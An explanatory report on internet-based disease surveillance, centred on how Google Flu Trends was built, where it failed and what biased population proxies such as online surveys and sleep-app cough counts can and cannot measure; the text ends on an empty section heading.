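# Automated Guidance from Population Signals: Lessons from Internet-Based Outbreak Detection

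## How online behaviour came to stand in for disease counts

Internet-based outbreak detection uses what people search for, post or report online to estimate how much disease is circulating, or to notice an outbreak before health agencies announce it. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends (GFT), a free service that ran from 2008 to 2015 and estimated flu levels from Google searches, first in the United States and later in more than two dozen other countries. GFT used searches as a population proxy, an aggregate measure of behaviour that stands in for the quantity of interest, in this case flu infections. Its output was a nowcast, an estimate of the current level of something whose official count arrives later.

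AI systems can now turn signals of this kind into written advice, or act on them, before anyone has looked at the result. How much GFT's history can teach us about such systems depends on how Google built GFT and how people used its estimates.

### Why official counts arrive late

A case of infectious disease reaches a national total only after several people have acted. Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues (2018), in *Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases*, divided the delay into stages. The patient waits before seeing a doctor, the doctor may wait before ordering a test, and the laboratory needs time to run it. Then the doctor or the laboratory notifies the local health department, which reports to a regional body, which reports to a national one. The reviewers applied a common standard to 45 studies of such systems, and only 13 described a system that delivered at least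 80% of its notifications on time.

The stages add up to weeks. Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, measured the time from first symptoms to a national report in the United States between 1999 and 2001. The median was 12 days for meningococcal disease and 40 for pertussis (whooping cough). Electronic reporting has since shortened some of these delays but not removed them. *Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic*, an evaluation of Philippine systems in early 2023, found that reports of flu-like illness from selected clinics still reached the regional health office a median of 14 days after first symptoms.

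Better office systems can help only after a patient has sought care. In *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024*, the median time was 11 days from first symptoms to taking a specimen and zero days from specimen to notification. Pertussis is an extreme case, since doctors rarely suspect it before the typical coughing fits begin. Still, no agency can count a patient who is at home deciding whether to see a doctor, and many such patients are already looking up their symptoms. MIT Technology Review's *Sick Searchers Help Track Flu* gave this as the reason search data could be a week to ten days ahead of doctors' reports.

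### What ILI and ILINet measure

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu in the United States through symptoms as well as laboratory results. It counts visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), which CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. About 4,000 outpatient providers in a network called ILINet report each week how many patients they saw and how many had ILI. In the 2024–25 season, their reports covered more than 124 million visits. CDC publishes the national percentage of visits that were for ILI, weighted by state population.

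CDC compares that percentage with a baseline, which is 3.1% for the 2025–26 season. The agency sets the baseline by averaging the percentages from weeks of low flu activity over the previous three seasons and adding two standard deviations to allow for ordinary week-to-week variation.

Influenza-like illness (ILI) includes any respiratory infection that produces the right symptoms, whichever pathogen caused it. The definition was somewhat narrower when Google Flu Trends was running, because until the 2021–22 season it excluded illness with a known cause other than flu. The ILI percentage is a share of all doctor visits, so it can also change when people make more or fewer visits for other reasons. In 2012–13, it peaked in Christmas week, when total visits fell, while the number of ILI visits peaked two weeks later (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014, *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the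 United States through Transformation*).

ILINet does not wait for laboratory results, so it is quick by the standards of official data. But as Martin and colleagues describe, CDC released its figure for a given week on the Friday of the following week, then revised it as further reports came in. Google built GFT to avoid that delay. ILINet supplied the reference data, the slower and more trusted measurements that Google used to fit and check its model. GFT therefore estimated visits for flu-like symptoms, not flu infections, although its name and much of the talk about it suggested otherwise.

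### How Google built the estimate

Others had already tried indirect signals, such as calls to telephone advice lines and sales of over-the-counter medicines. In *Social media*, Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) describe an attempt from the Canadian flu season of 2004–05. Google did not share search data with researchers at the time, so they placed an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" and counted the clicks, which rose and fell with confirmed cases.

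In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues at Google and the CDC used Google's own search logs from 2003 to 2008 to compile weekly counts by state for 50 million of the most common queries. A query was an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted separately. The team divided each count by the total number of searches in that state that week so that growing use of Google would not look like a rise in flu.

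Next they scored every query on how well it matched ILINet. The team had 128 weeks of ILI percentages for each of CDC's nine surveillance regions. In each region, they fitted a small model that used a single query to estimate the ILI percentages in 96 of those weeks, checked its estimates against the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been used once as a check. Four rounds in nine regions gave 36 correlations per query, which they combined into one score. (A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) In all, they fitted 450 million models. The ranking took no account of what the words meant, so a query about shoes would have scored well if searches for it had risen and fallen with the ILI percentages.

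The team then added up different numbers of the best-scoring queries and found that the top 45 gave the best match on weeks not used in the fitting. All 45 were plausibly linked to flu, covering symptoms, cold remedies, antibiotics and complications such as pneumonia. Lower-ranked topics included high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season. Adding the 81st-ranked query, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.

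The combined share of these 45 queries among all searches is Q. One equation converts it into an estimate:

logit(ILI) = b0 + b1·logit(Q)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It puts percentages on an unbounded scale, so a straight line can describe the relation without producing estimates below 0% or above 100%. The intercept b0 sets the general level, and b1 sets how strongly estimated ILI changes with searches. Ginsberg and colleagues left b0 out of the equation in *Nature*, but Google's copy of the paper includes it. They fitted one equation for the whole country, pooling all 1,152 weekly data points from the nine regions.

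To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose b0 is 1.5, b1 is 0.9, and 0.4% of a region's searches this week match one of the 45 queries.

1. The log-odds of Q are ln(0.004/0.996) = −5.52.
2. Multiplying by b1 gives −4.97, and adding b0 gives −3.47.
3. Turning the log-odds back into a share gives e^(−3.47)/(1 + e^(−3.47)) = 0.030.

The nowcast is that 3.0% of doctor visits are for ILI. If the search share doubles to 0.8%, the same steps give 5.5%. Only the search share, Q, varies from week to week, so the reason for the doubling does not affect the estimate. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could prompt searches that set off a false alert. They also wrote that the system was not a replacement for traditional surveillance or laboratory diagnosis.

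Finally, they tested the model on 42 further weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used to choose queries or fit the equation. The average correlation with CDC's figures was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. The team also ran early versions live through the 2007–08 season and sent CDC the estimates each week, one to two weeks ahead of CDC's own reports. On 3 March 2008, for instance, the model showed that ILI in the mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, and CDC's data later confirmed it. These results were good evidence that the method could follow a normal winter, but hardly evidence of anything more, since only seasonal flu had circulated in the years the logs covered.

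### From launch to closure

- 11 November 2008: Google opened GFT for the United States, as it explained the next day in Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008). The paper appeared in *Nature* the following February.
- Spring 2009: a new H1N1 influenza virus began to spread, and GFT missed the first wave of the pandemic.
- 24 September 2009: Google launched an updated US model, fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months. According to Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, it used about 160 queries where the original had used about 40. By the time they wrote, GFT covered 28 countries.
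- 2011 to 2013: the US estimates ran too high.
- October 2013: Google announced a retrained US model, built by the original method.
- 31 October 2014: Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced a US model that would take in CDC's figures as the season went on. Earlier versions had used them only in training.
- 20 August 2015: Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced the end of the company's own flu site. Google kept the historical estimates available and offered its search signals to CDC, Columbia University and a group at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard.

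### Systems that scan the news

A second family of systems looks for reports of unusual events rather than estimating levels of disease. Public health agencies call this event-based surveillance, which *Epidemic intelligence activities among national public and animal health agencies* describes as the use of unofficial, unverified and unstructured information. The oldest well-known example is ProMED, an e-mail network founded in 1993 whose members share news of outbreaks. *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring* reports that it had nearly 40,000 subscribers by 2007. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009) describe two more systems, which they helped to build, in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), begun in 1997 by the Canadian government and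 the World Health Organization (WHO), searched news feeds every 15 minutes and handled about 4,000 articles a day. Software published the articles that scored highest for relevance, and analysts judged the doubtful ones. HealthMap, running since 2006, sorted news and official notices by disease and place and put them on a public map. These systems have detected outbreaks early; of 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001, GPHIN had picked up 56% first.

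### From illness to guidance

Both families can be described by one chain:

illness → behaviour → signal → estimate → guidance → behaviour

Someone falls ill and searches for "early signs of the flu". Google includes the search in the weekly share of flu-related searches, which is the signal, and the equation turns the signal into an estimate. A person or program then uses the estimate to give guidance, such as a warning to hospitals or advice to get vaccinated. People who receive the guidance see a doctor, buy medicine or search again, and their new searches enter the next week's signal. In a news-scanning system, the behaviour is reporters and doctors writing about an outbreak, and the estimate is a judgement that the outbreak is probably real.

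Systems differ in how far along this chain they run without a person. Four degrees of automation are worth separating:

| Degree | What the system issues | What people still decide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A chart for experts | When to look, what it means, whether to act | Officials consult a graph of estimated ILI |
| Second | An alert to experts | What it means and whether to act | A health department gets a message when the estimate crosses a set line |
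| Third | Advice sent to the public | Whether to follow it, each person alone | Residents get a text urging them to be vaccinated this week |
| Fourth | An action triggered directly | Nothing, unless someone steps in | Software sends extra vaccine to a region |

Automated guidance, meaning advice, alerts or instructions that no person approves individually, begins at the second degree. Real systems do not always fit in one row. GPHIN e-mailed alerts to its users, but its analysts helped choose them. HealthMap processed its alerts automatically, although a person looked through them once a day. More recently, *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* describes EPIWATCH, an AI-based system that automatically generates early warnings from open sources.

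Surveillance with little automation can still be fast. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Korean disease agency used a WHO platform that collects news and other open reports. Between June and October 2023, the platform gathered 99,945 items. Eight trained staff cut these to 2,844 possible signals and, after checking, kept 425 as events that might threaten the country. WHO also posted fifteen of the agency's events during that period. The staff had found eight of them before WHO posted them, by about 20 days on average, and had learned of the other seven from WHO.

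GFT was at the first degree. Its site offered a chart of flu activity and a map of the states. Lyn Finelli, CDC's head of flu surveillance, said in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) that her staff would look at the data daily or several times a week. If something stood out, they would talk to Google and then alert state and local health departments. The site was open to everyone, and Google hoped the general public would use it too, but visitors found an estimate there and had to decide for themselves what to do about it.

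GFT's record provides only indirect evidence about alerts, public advice and triggered actions. An estimate that is twice as high as it should be is equally wrong whoever receives it, but the consequences depend on the steps that follow. In CDC's plan for GFT, those steps were conversations between epidemiologists, Google's engineers and local health officials.

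## What a population proxy measures, and whom it leaves out

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named for. GFT was named for flu, but a search for "flu symptoms" shows only that someone was concerned or curious. That person may have influenza or a cold, be caring for a feverish child, or have read a news story about flu. A doctor visit shows a decision to seek care, which depends on the illness, cost, distance and the time of year. Only a laboratory test detects influenza itself, and only in patients whose doctors sent a specimen.

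A proxy can also measure the right thing in a group that doesn't represent the population. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) explains that survey researchers call this a representation error and distinguish it from measurement error. GFT was subject to both. Counting a healthy person who searched after reading the news was a measurement error, and missing an ill person who never went online was a representation error.

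### Searches against laboratory tests

*Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) checked GFT against laboratory-confirmed influenza. The study used GFT's national estimates, CDC's ILI percentages, and the share of specimens that tested positive for influenza at about 140 US laboratories. The data covered 166 weeks in five flu seasons, from 2003–04 to 2007–08, excluding summers. They ended in May 2008 to keep the 2009 pandemic out of the comparison.

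| Correlation between | All five seasons | 2003–04 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFT and ILI | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GFT and positive tests | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ILI and positive tests | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

CDC's clinic data therefore tracked the virus better than GFT did. In an ordinary winter such as 2007–08, the two did almost equally well. Much of the gap came from 2003–04, when flu arrived early, many children died of it and the press paid more attention than usual. Nine weeks had an outsized influence on GFT's correlation with the laboratory results, and seven of them fell in November and December 2003. When Ortiz and colleagues removed such weeks from both comparisons, the correlations were 0.82 for GFT and 0.86 for the clinic data. This partly defends GFT, but health officials most need a good estimate in an unusual season.

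The laboratory figures are also imperfect, because laboratories test only the samples doctors choose to send. A change in testing habits can therefore change the share of positive results even when the amount of flu stays the same. Ortiz and colleagues thought that testing, care-seeking and searching might all have been different in 2003–04, but they could not separate the three with their data.

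They also tested whether searches ran ahead of infections, in which case GFT should have matched the following week's laboratory results better than the current week's. Over the five seasons, the correlation was slightly lower with later results, at 0.69 for one week later and 0.66 for two, although in 2003–04 it rose with the delay. GFT's advantage was mostly that Google could publish sooner.

### Why a 0.97 match did not settle the matter

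Ortiz and colleagues also repeated Google's own comparison with regional ILI figures for 2007–08 and got the same average correlation, 0.97. This showed only that search data could reproduce ILI figures. In studies that tested patients with ILI during flu season, between 20% and 70% had influenza. Even a model that reproduced ILI figures perfectly could not distinguish a bad week for flu from a bad week for other respiratory viruses.

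Two measures can each correlate strongly with a third but less strongly with each other. The correlation was 0.94 between GFT and ILI and 0.85 between ILI and positive tests, so the correlation between GFT and positive tests could have been anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. If GFT's departures from ILI had been unrelated to flu, it would have been about 0.80, the product of the two. It was actually 0.72, which means that in weeks when GFT was higher than the ILI percentage would suggest, the share of positive tests tended to be lower than the ILI percentage would suggest.

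Correlation also doesn't measure scale, since doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports an example from the 2012–13 season. GFT's estimates accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in national ILI, but they put the season's illness above the normal baseline at 2.68 times CDC's figure. In New York City, compared with emergency department visits, they accounted for 94% of the weekly variation but put the excess illness at 2.96 times the observed figure. A hospital planning beds from those estimates would have known roughly when illness was rising and falling but greatly overestimated how much there was.

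### Whom the data leave out

GFT could count only people who searched on Google. Fitting the model to ILI figures hid part of this problem. If older people rarely search, for example, the fitted equation assigns more illness to each search by everyone else. This compensation works as long as flu strikes the age groups in the same proportions as in the years used for fitting. Olson and colleagues listed a change in the ages of those affected as one possible reason for GFT's later errors.

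It is tempting to think that billions of searches must make up for a few missing groups. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for how far they can. For the average of any recorded data,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among the people recorded minus the average in the whole population. The fraction of the population recorded is f, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ on the quantity of interest. The data-defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether the data include that person. It is close to zero under random sampling and positive if people with high values are more likely to be included.

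The formula follows from the definition of an average. Let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. The error then equals the covariance of R with the quantity of interest, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), the square root in the formula. The derivation assumes nothing about the population, but the recorded values have to be correct.

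Suppose 250,000 out of 250 million adults answer an online question about whether they have had a vaccine. Half of all adults have had it, and ρ is 0.005.

1. The fraction recorded is 0.001, so √(0.999/0.001) = 31.6.
2. For a yes-or-no quantity split evenly, σ is 0.5.
3. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, so the survey reports 57.9% where the truth is 50%.

A random sample would need only 40 people (f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²) to have a typical error of that size. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses is about ±0.2 percentage points, so anyone relying on it would be very confident in a figure that is wrong by 7.9 points.

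Even a correlation of 0.005 can reflect a sizeable difference in behaviour. In this example, it means that about 116 of every 100,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 84 of every 100,000 unvaccinated adults. If the two groups kept responding in the same ratio, inviting twice as many people would still produce an estimate of 57.9%, but with a narrower margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people who reported supporting Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that value, 2.3 million responses carry about as much information as 400 random ones.

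Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has responded. It takes an outside measurement of the truth.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

CDC's counts of doses given during the US vaccination campaign provided a benchmark for surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared estimates from three online surveys with CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

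| Survey | Typical size | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and e-mails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with internet access and tablets for those who had none | 4 points |

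The smallest survey did best, with margins of error that included CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have.

Part of the reason is who answered. The Facebook survey's operators adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race. After adjustment, people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and the shares of Black and Asian adults were about half what they should have been. Less educated adults were also less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high, so some of the bias must lie within these groups. For instance, people who answer questions about a pandemic may be keener on vaccines than people of the same age and education who don't.

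The wording of the question may also have mattered. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculated that this made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer truthfully. Meng's formula can't test that explanation, because it assumes that every recorded answer is true. Reinhart and Tibshirani give the example of an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to be vaccinated. If the true rate is 50%, the survey's estimate is 50 points too high, even with no bias in who responded.

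Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 with a benchmark and found estimates ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Most were too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low, so subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected them all.

### When a biased proxy can still track change

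Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that Bradley and colleagues had judged it on a task it was not built for. The survey was designed to detect local rises in COVID-19 symptoms within days, which requires a large sample in every major city and county. It can detect a rise even if its estimates of the level of symptoms are wrong. The change in an estimate equals the true change plus any change in the bias, so a constant bias cancels out.

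The survey asked people whether they knew anyone in their community who was ill. Reinhart and Tibshirani report that, for much of the pandemic, the answers followed confirmed cases more closely than several other indicators did, including some drawn from doctors' insurance claims.

For vaccination, however, the error did not stay constant. It grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, which Bradley and colleagues took as evidence that the survey also mismeasured changes over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani answered with a simple model in which the error grows even though nobody's chance of responding changes. Half the population is eager and half is hesitant. Hesitant people are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true rate. When the true rate rises from 15% to 60%, the estimate rises from 18%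 to 72%, and the error grows from 3 points to 12.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on the survey's data from February to May 2021. The median error was 12.8 points for the vaccination rate but 0.7 points for its weekly change. Each week's survey data were worth about 15 random responses for estimating the rate and about 10,000 for estimating the change. In India, the corresponding figures were 2 and about 1,900.

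These results support the reply, but the true rate was rising by only about 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is a fifth of the change. The weekly errors also added up. Over the whole period, the survey's estimate rose from 20.7% to 76.9%, while CDC's figure rose from 15.6% to 61.9%. The survey overstated the total gain by about 21%, close to the 20% in the simple model.

How much a biased proxy can tell us about change therefore depends on the form of the bias:

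- If the estimate is always too high by the same number of points, every change is correct.
- If it is always too high by the same ratio, percentage growth and the timing of peaks are correct, but every rise and fall is too large.
- If the bias itself moves, a change in the estimate may have nothing to do with the disease.

Even a bias that stays constant over time is a problem for anyone who acts when an estimate crosses a fixed threshold, because that decision depends on the estimate's absolute level.

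A biased proxy can reliably compare groups or places only if its bias is similar in each. In late March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's ranking, though this rose to 0.78 by May. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the states were hard to rank in March because their rates were so similar, and calculated that even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. That is a fair defence of the survey, but its ranking would still have been a poor guide for an official deciding in March where to send help.

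### Coughs recorded by a sleep app

A newer proxy avoids some of GFT's difficulties. On 3 September 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced the results of a study with Sleep Cycle, whose smartphone app detects and counts coughs while the user sleeps. Users don't have to feel worried, type anything or call a doctor. UKHSA's *AI sleep data could provide one-week early warning of flu and COVID-19* (2026) presents this independence from care-seeking as a main advantage.

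Sleep Cycle's *AI Sleep Data Could Provide One-Week Early Warning of Flu and COVID-19* describes a study that used data from January 2023 to January 2026. The researchers calculated total coughs, coughs per user and coughs per hour of sleep, and compared these with calls about respiratory infections to NHS 111, England's non-emergency medical advice line, with the share of flu and COVID-19 tests that were positive, and with hospital admissions.

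Sleep Cycle's *A Passive Signal That Tracks Respiratory Illness in Near Real Time* reports that coughs followed NHS 111 calls most closely. The two moved almost in step in all seven NHS regions, even after the researchers removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends. That is a harder test than a plain correlation, since almost anything that peaks in winter will correlate with flu. The links with flu and COVID-19 individually were weaker. The company describes the signal as a broad barometer of respiratory symptoms and notes that it also counts coughs from asthma and irritants in the air. Its construct validity therefore looks good for coughing and reasonable for respiratory illness in general, but weaker for flu, which both announcements name in their titles.

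One of the two cough measures adjusted for the number of users or hours of sleep peaked about a week before the share of positive flu tests, and both peaked about a week before the share of positive COVID-19 tests. Sleep Cycle calls these early signals modest and says they varied by region. Since coughs moved almost in step with NHS 111 calls, the calls may well have led the test results by about a week too. The app's more dependable advantage is faster reporting. *Could your night-time cough help predict the next wave of flu* (Geddes, 2026) quotes the researchers as putting the delay at less than one day, compared with several days for UKHSA's existing sources. The study compared when each signal rose, so the one-week lead does not include this difference in reporting time.

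Coverage is the least certain part, because neither UKHSA's announcement nor the company's gives the age, income or health of the users in England. The data come from people who own a smartphone, have installed a sleep app and leave it running overnight. According to Geddes, they also opt in to sharing their data with researchers and public authorities. Young children and the very old, who are at high risk from flu, are presumably rare among them. Dividing coughs by the number of users, much as Google divided flu searches by all searches, prevents growth in the app's popularity from looking like an epidemic. It does not correct for changes in who uses the app.

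If the mix of users is steady, the app could track the rise and fall of respiratory illness even if its users don't represent the population well. The agreement with NHS 111 calls over three years is encouraging on that point, but the researchers found it in seasons that had already ended. Sleep Cycle proposes adding the data to a surveillance dashboard next, so that health officials can compare them with existing indicators during a season.

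## Overfitting: choosing a few signals from millions

The Sleep Cycle study began with one signal, coughing, that has an obvious link to respiratory illness. Google began with 50 million queries and kept the ones that had best matched past ILI figures. Choosing signals this way risks overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that do not recur in new data. Each of Google's trial models was simple, a straight line based on a single query, so the risk came from the number of candidates. Among 50 million queries, some that have nothing to do with flu will match past ILI figures by chance.

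### How good a match luck can produce

Suppose a team compares N unrelated series with the ILI percentages over n independent weeks. For any one series, the probability of a correlation stronger than r, positive or negative, is roughly (1 − r²)^(n/2). Multiplying this by N gives the number of series that should do that well by luck. The best one will be close to the value of r at which that number equals one:

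best correlation by luck ≈ √(1 − N^(−2/n))

In *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, Zhang (2015) proved a more exact version with n − 2 in place of n, which makes little difference here. With N at 50 million, the result depends on how many of Google's data points were independent.

| Independent points, n | Assumption | Best correlation by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | Every week in every region is independent | 0.17 |
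| 128 | The nine regions rise and fall together | 0.49 |
| 25 | Neighbouring weeks are also much alike | 0.87 |

The first row is far too optimistic. *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2013) estimated ILI in each of ten US regions from the other nine during the 2011–12 season. The correlation with the true figures was at least 0.87 in every region but one. A second or third region therefore adds much less information than its number of data points suggests.

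Weeks aren't independent either. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015), the previous week's ILI percentage had a correlation of 0.96 with the current one. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of independent weeks by multiplying the actual number by (1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the week-to-week correlations of the two series. If a is 0.96 for ILI and b is 0.7 for a typical query, 128 weeks are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. The 0.7 is an assumption, and the estimate would be lower for smoother queries.

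A chance correlation of 0.87 would have looked impressive, since GFT's finished model had an average correlation of 0.90 on the weeks used to fit it. Discarding most of the queries beforehand would have helped little. With 5 million candidates rather than 50 million, the best chance correlation over 25 independent weeks is still 0.84. Doubling the record to 50 independent weeks instead lowers it to 0.71.

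Combining several signals that match a target by chance makes the false match even closer. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports simulations with 60 observations and either 800 or 6,400 variables, all unrelated to one another. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other was higher with 6,400 variables than with 800, and the best combination of four others matched the first variable even more closely. GFT was partly protected from this problem because it added its queries together without giving each its own weight.

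Google scored each query on weeks left out of the fitting. This guards against a model with too many parameters, but not against choosing queries that matched the data by chance, because Google used the same scores to select from 50 million queries. Requiring a good match in all nine regions was a better safeguard, to the extent that the regions differed.

Luck probably wasn't GFT's main problem, though. Only a tiny share of all searches concern illness, so a list produced by luck would have covered all sorts of subjects. Ginsberg and colleagues deliberately did not filter out unrelated queries beforehand, partly because finding them at the top of the ranking would have shown that the method was invalid. GFT's 45 queries were all plausibly about flu, and its correlation of 0.97 in the final test was far higher than lucky matches should have produced.

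### Queries that followed the winter

A query can also match flu because both are seasonal. Unlike a chance match, a seasonal one recurs every year. High school basketball is the famous example, but there were many others. Of the 55 queries ranked just below GFT's 45, 19 were unrelated to flu, and these accounted for 56% of the searches in that group.

A widely read 2014 critique claimed that Google's developers had weeded out seasonal search terms, such as basketball queries, and that this ad hoc fix should have warned them of overfitting. It called the original Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". In the original paper, however, the basketball queries ranked below the automatic cut-off, which doesn't match the story that someone removed them by hand.

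The second part of the criticism is better supported. An automatic cut-off judged on flu-season weeks can remove only queries that track the winter season poorly, so it leaves in those that track it well, including queries about other winter illnesses.

Later researchers could see how common seasonal matches were by using Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the queries most correlated with any series a user supplied. In *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) gave it US flu figures from June 2004 to March 2009, just before the pandemic. Only 21 of the 100 queries it returned were about illness. Most of the rest concerned baseball's spring training, college holidays and indoor sports, with "snow goose" and "banff film festival" further down. The tool used national data, so a query didn't have to match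 in nine separate regions, which may be why this list was much worse than Google's.

Hansen and colleagues then calculated the average flu level for each week of the year and subtracted it from the observed figures. What remained was the part of each season that could not be predicted from the time of year. When they ranked the same 100 queries by correlation with this remainder, all 21 illness queries were in the top 23, and 19 of them were in the top 21.

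However, the most relevant queries did not always give the smallest errors. In models that also used past ILI figures, the best results came from queries chosen to fit a smooth yearly cycle, and only three of the top five queries were about illness. A team choosing by average error alone would have picked that model, but Hansen and colleagues doubted that such models would be accurate in a season that differed greatly from the usual pattern.

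Yang, Santillana and Kou did a similar search with data from January 2004 to March 2009. Their list was much cleaner, but 18 of its 100 queries still had no connection with illness, among them "march vacation", "aloha ski" and "virginia wrestling". When they extended the data to May 2010, these queries disappeared. The extra 14 months included flu in spring and a peak in October, when few people searched for basketball standings.

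### The first wave of the 2009 pandemic

The new H1N1 virus reached the United States in the spring of 2009, giving Google its own unusual season to learn from. Ginsberg and colleagues had written that they couldn't be certain how people would search in a pandemic. People who fell ill might use the same queries as before, or worried healthy people might search too and push the estimates too high. The original model's estimates in 2009 turned out to be too low.

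Cook and colleagues, three of them at Google and one at CDC, compared the original model with the one that replaced it in September 2009. They measured each model's correlation with ILINet and its root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives large misses extra weight. The errors below are in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Period | Original: correlation | Original: error | Updated: correlation | Updated: error |
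|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, from September 2003 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave, late March to early August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |
| Both waves together | 0.912 | 1.8 | 0.989 | 0.5 |

The original model's correlation over both waves was 0.912, slightly higher than before the pandemic. That figure does not reflect the model's failure in the first wave, because ILI varied much more in the second wave and those weeks dominated the combined correlation.

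Olson and colleagues measured how much illness the original model had missed in the first wave by adding up how far each week's ILI percentage rose above the normal baseline. The total was 10.3 percentage points in CDC's data but only 0.3 in GFT's. In New York City, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while GFT's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

They also found that GFT accounted for 91% of the weekly variation in national ILI during the same wave, a correlation of about 0.95. Cook and colleagues had started their first wave four weeks earlier and left out two weeks around the start of May because of enormous media attention. National ILI peaked in one of the omitted weeks, so a single shared spike may explain most of the difference between 0.95 and 0.29. GFT showed almost no epidemic on either calculation.

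The queries help explain why. In the original model, 48% of the search volume came from queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms. Another 16% concerned related diseases such as strep throat, and 12% concerned antibiotics. Queries about the symptoms of flu itself made up only 8%. This mix had worked well in winter, when all these illnesses are common. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the earlier relationship with ILI predicted, while "symptoms of flu" continued to track ILI closely.

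Season doesn't fully explain the original model's errors, because the largest ones came in the autumn. Cook and colleagues suggested that people had changed how they searched, and that the ILINet figures might have been somewhat high in the first wave because people with mild illness were quicker to see a doctor.

For the updated model, Google used the same basic method but added data from 29 March to 13 September 2009. Among the selected queries, complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17% of search volume, and flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The five and a half months of unusual data changed the selection more than any new statistical technique did, though some of the change may have come from Google's decision to admit less common queries as candidates.

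Google had fitted the updated model to the first wave, so its correlation of 0.945 in that wave shows only that some set of queries could describe the wave afterwards. The second wave was a fairer test because the training data ended in mid-September and ILI peaked in October. The updated model placed the national peak in the right week, but Olson and colleagues found that it underestimated the autumn's excess illness by 26%.

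### Why the held-out season looked fine

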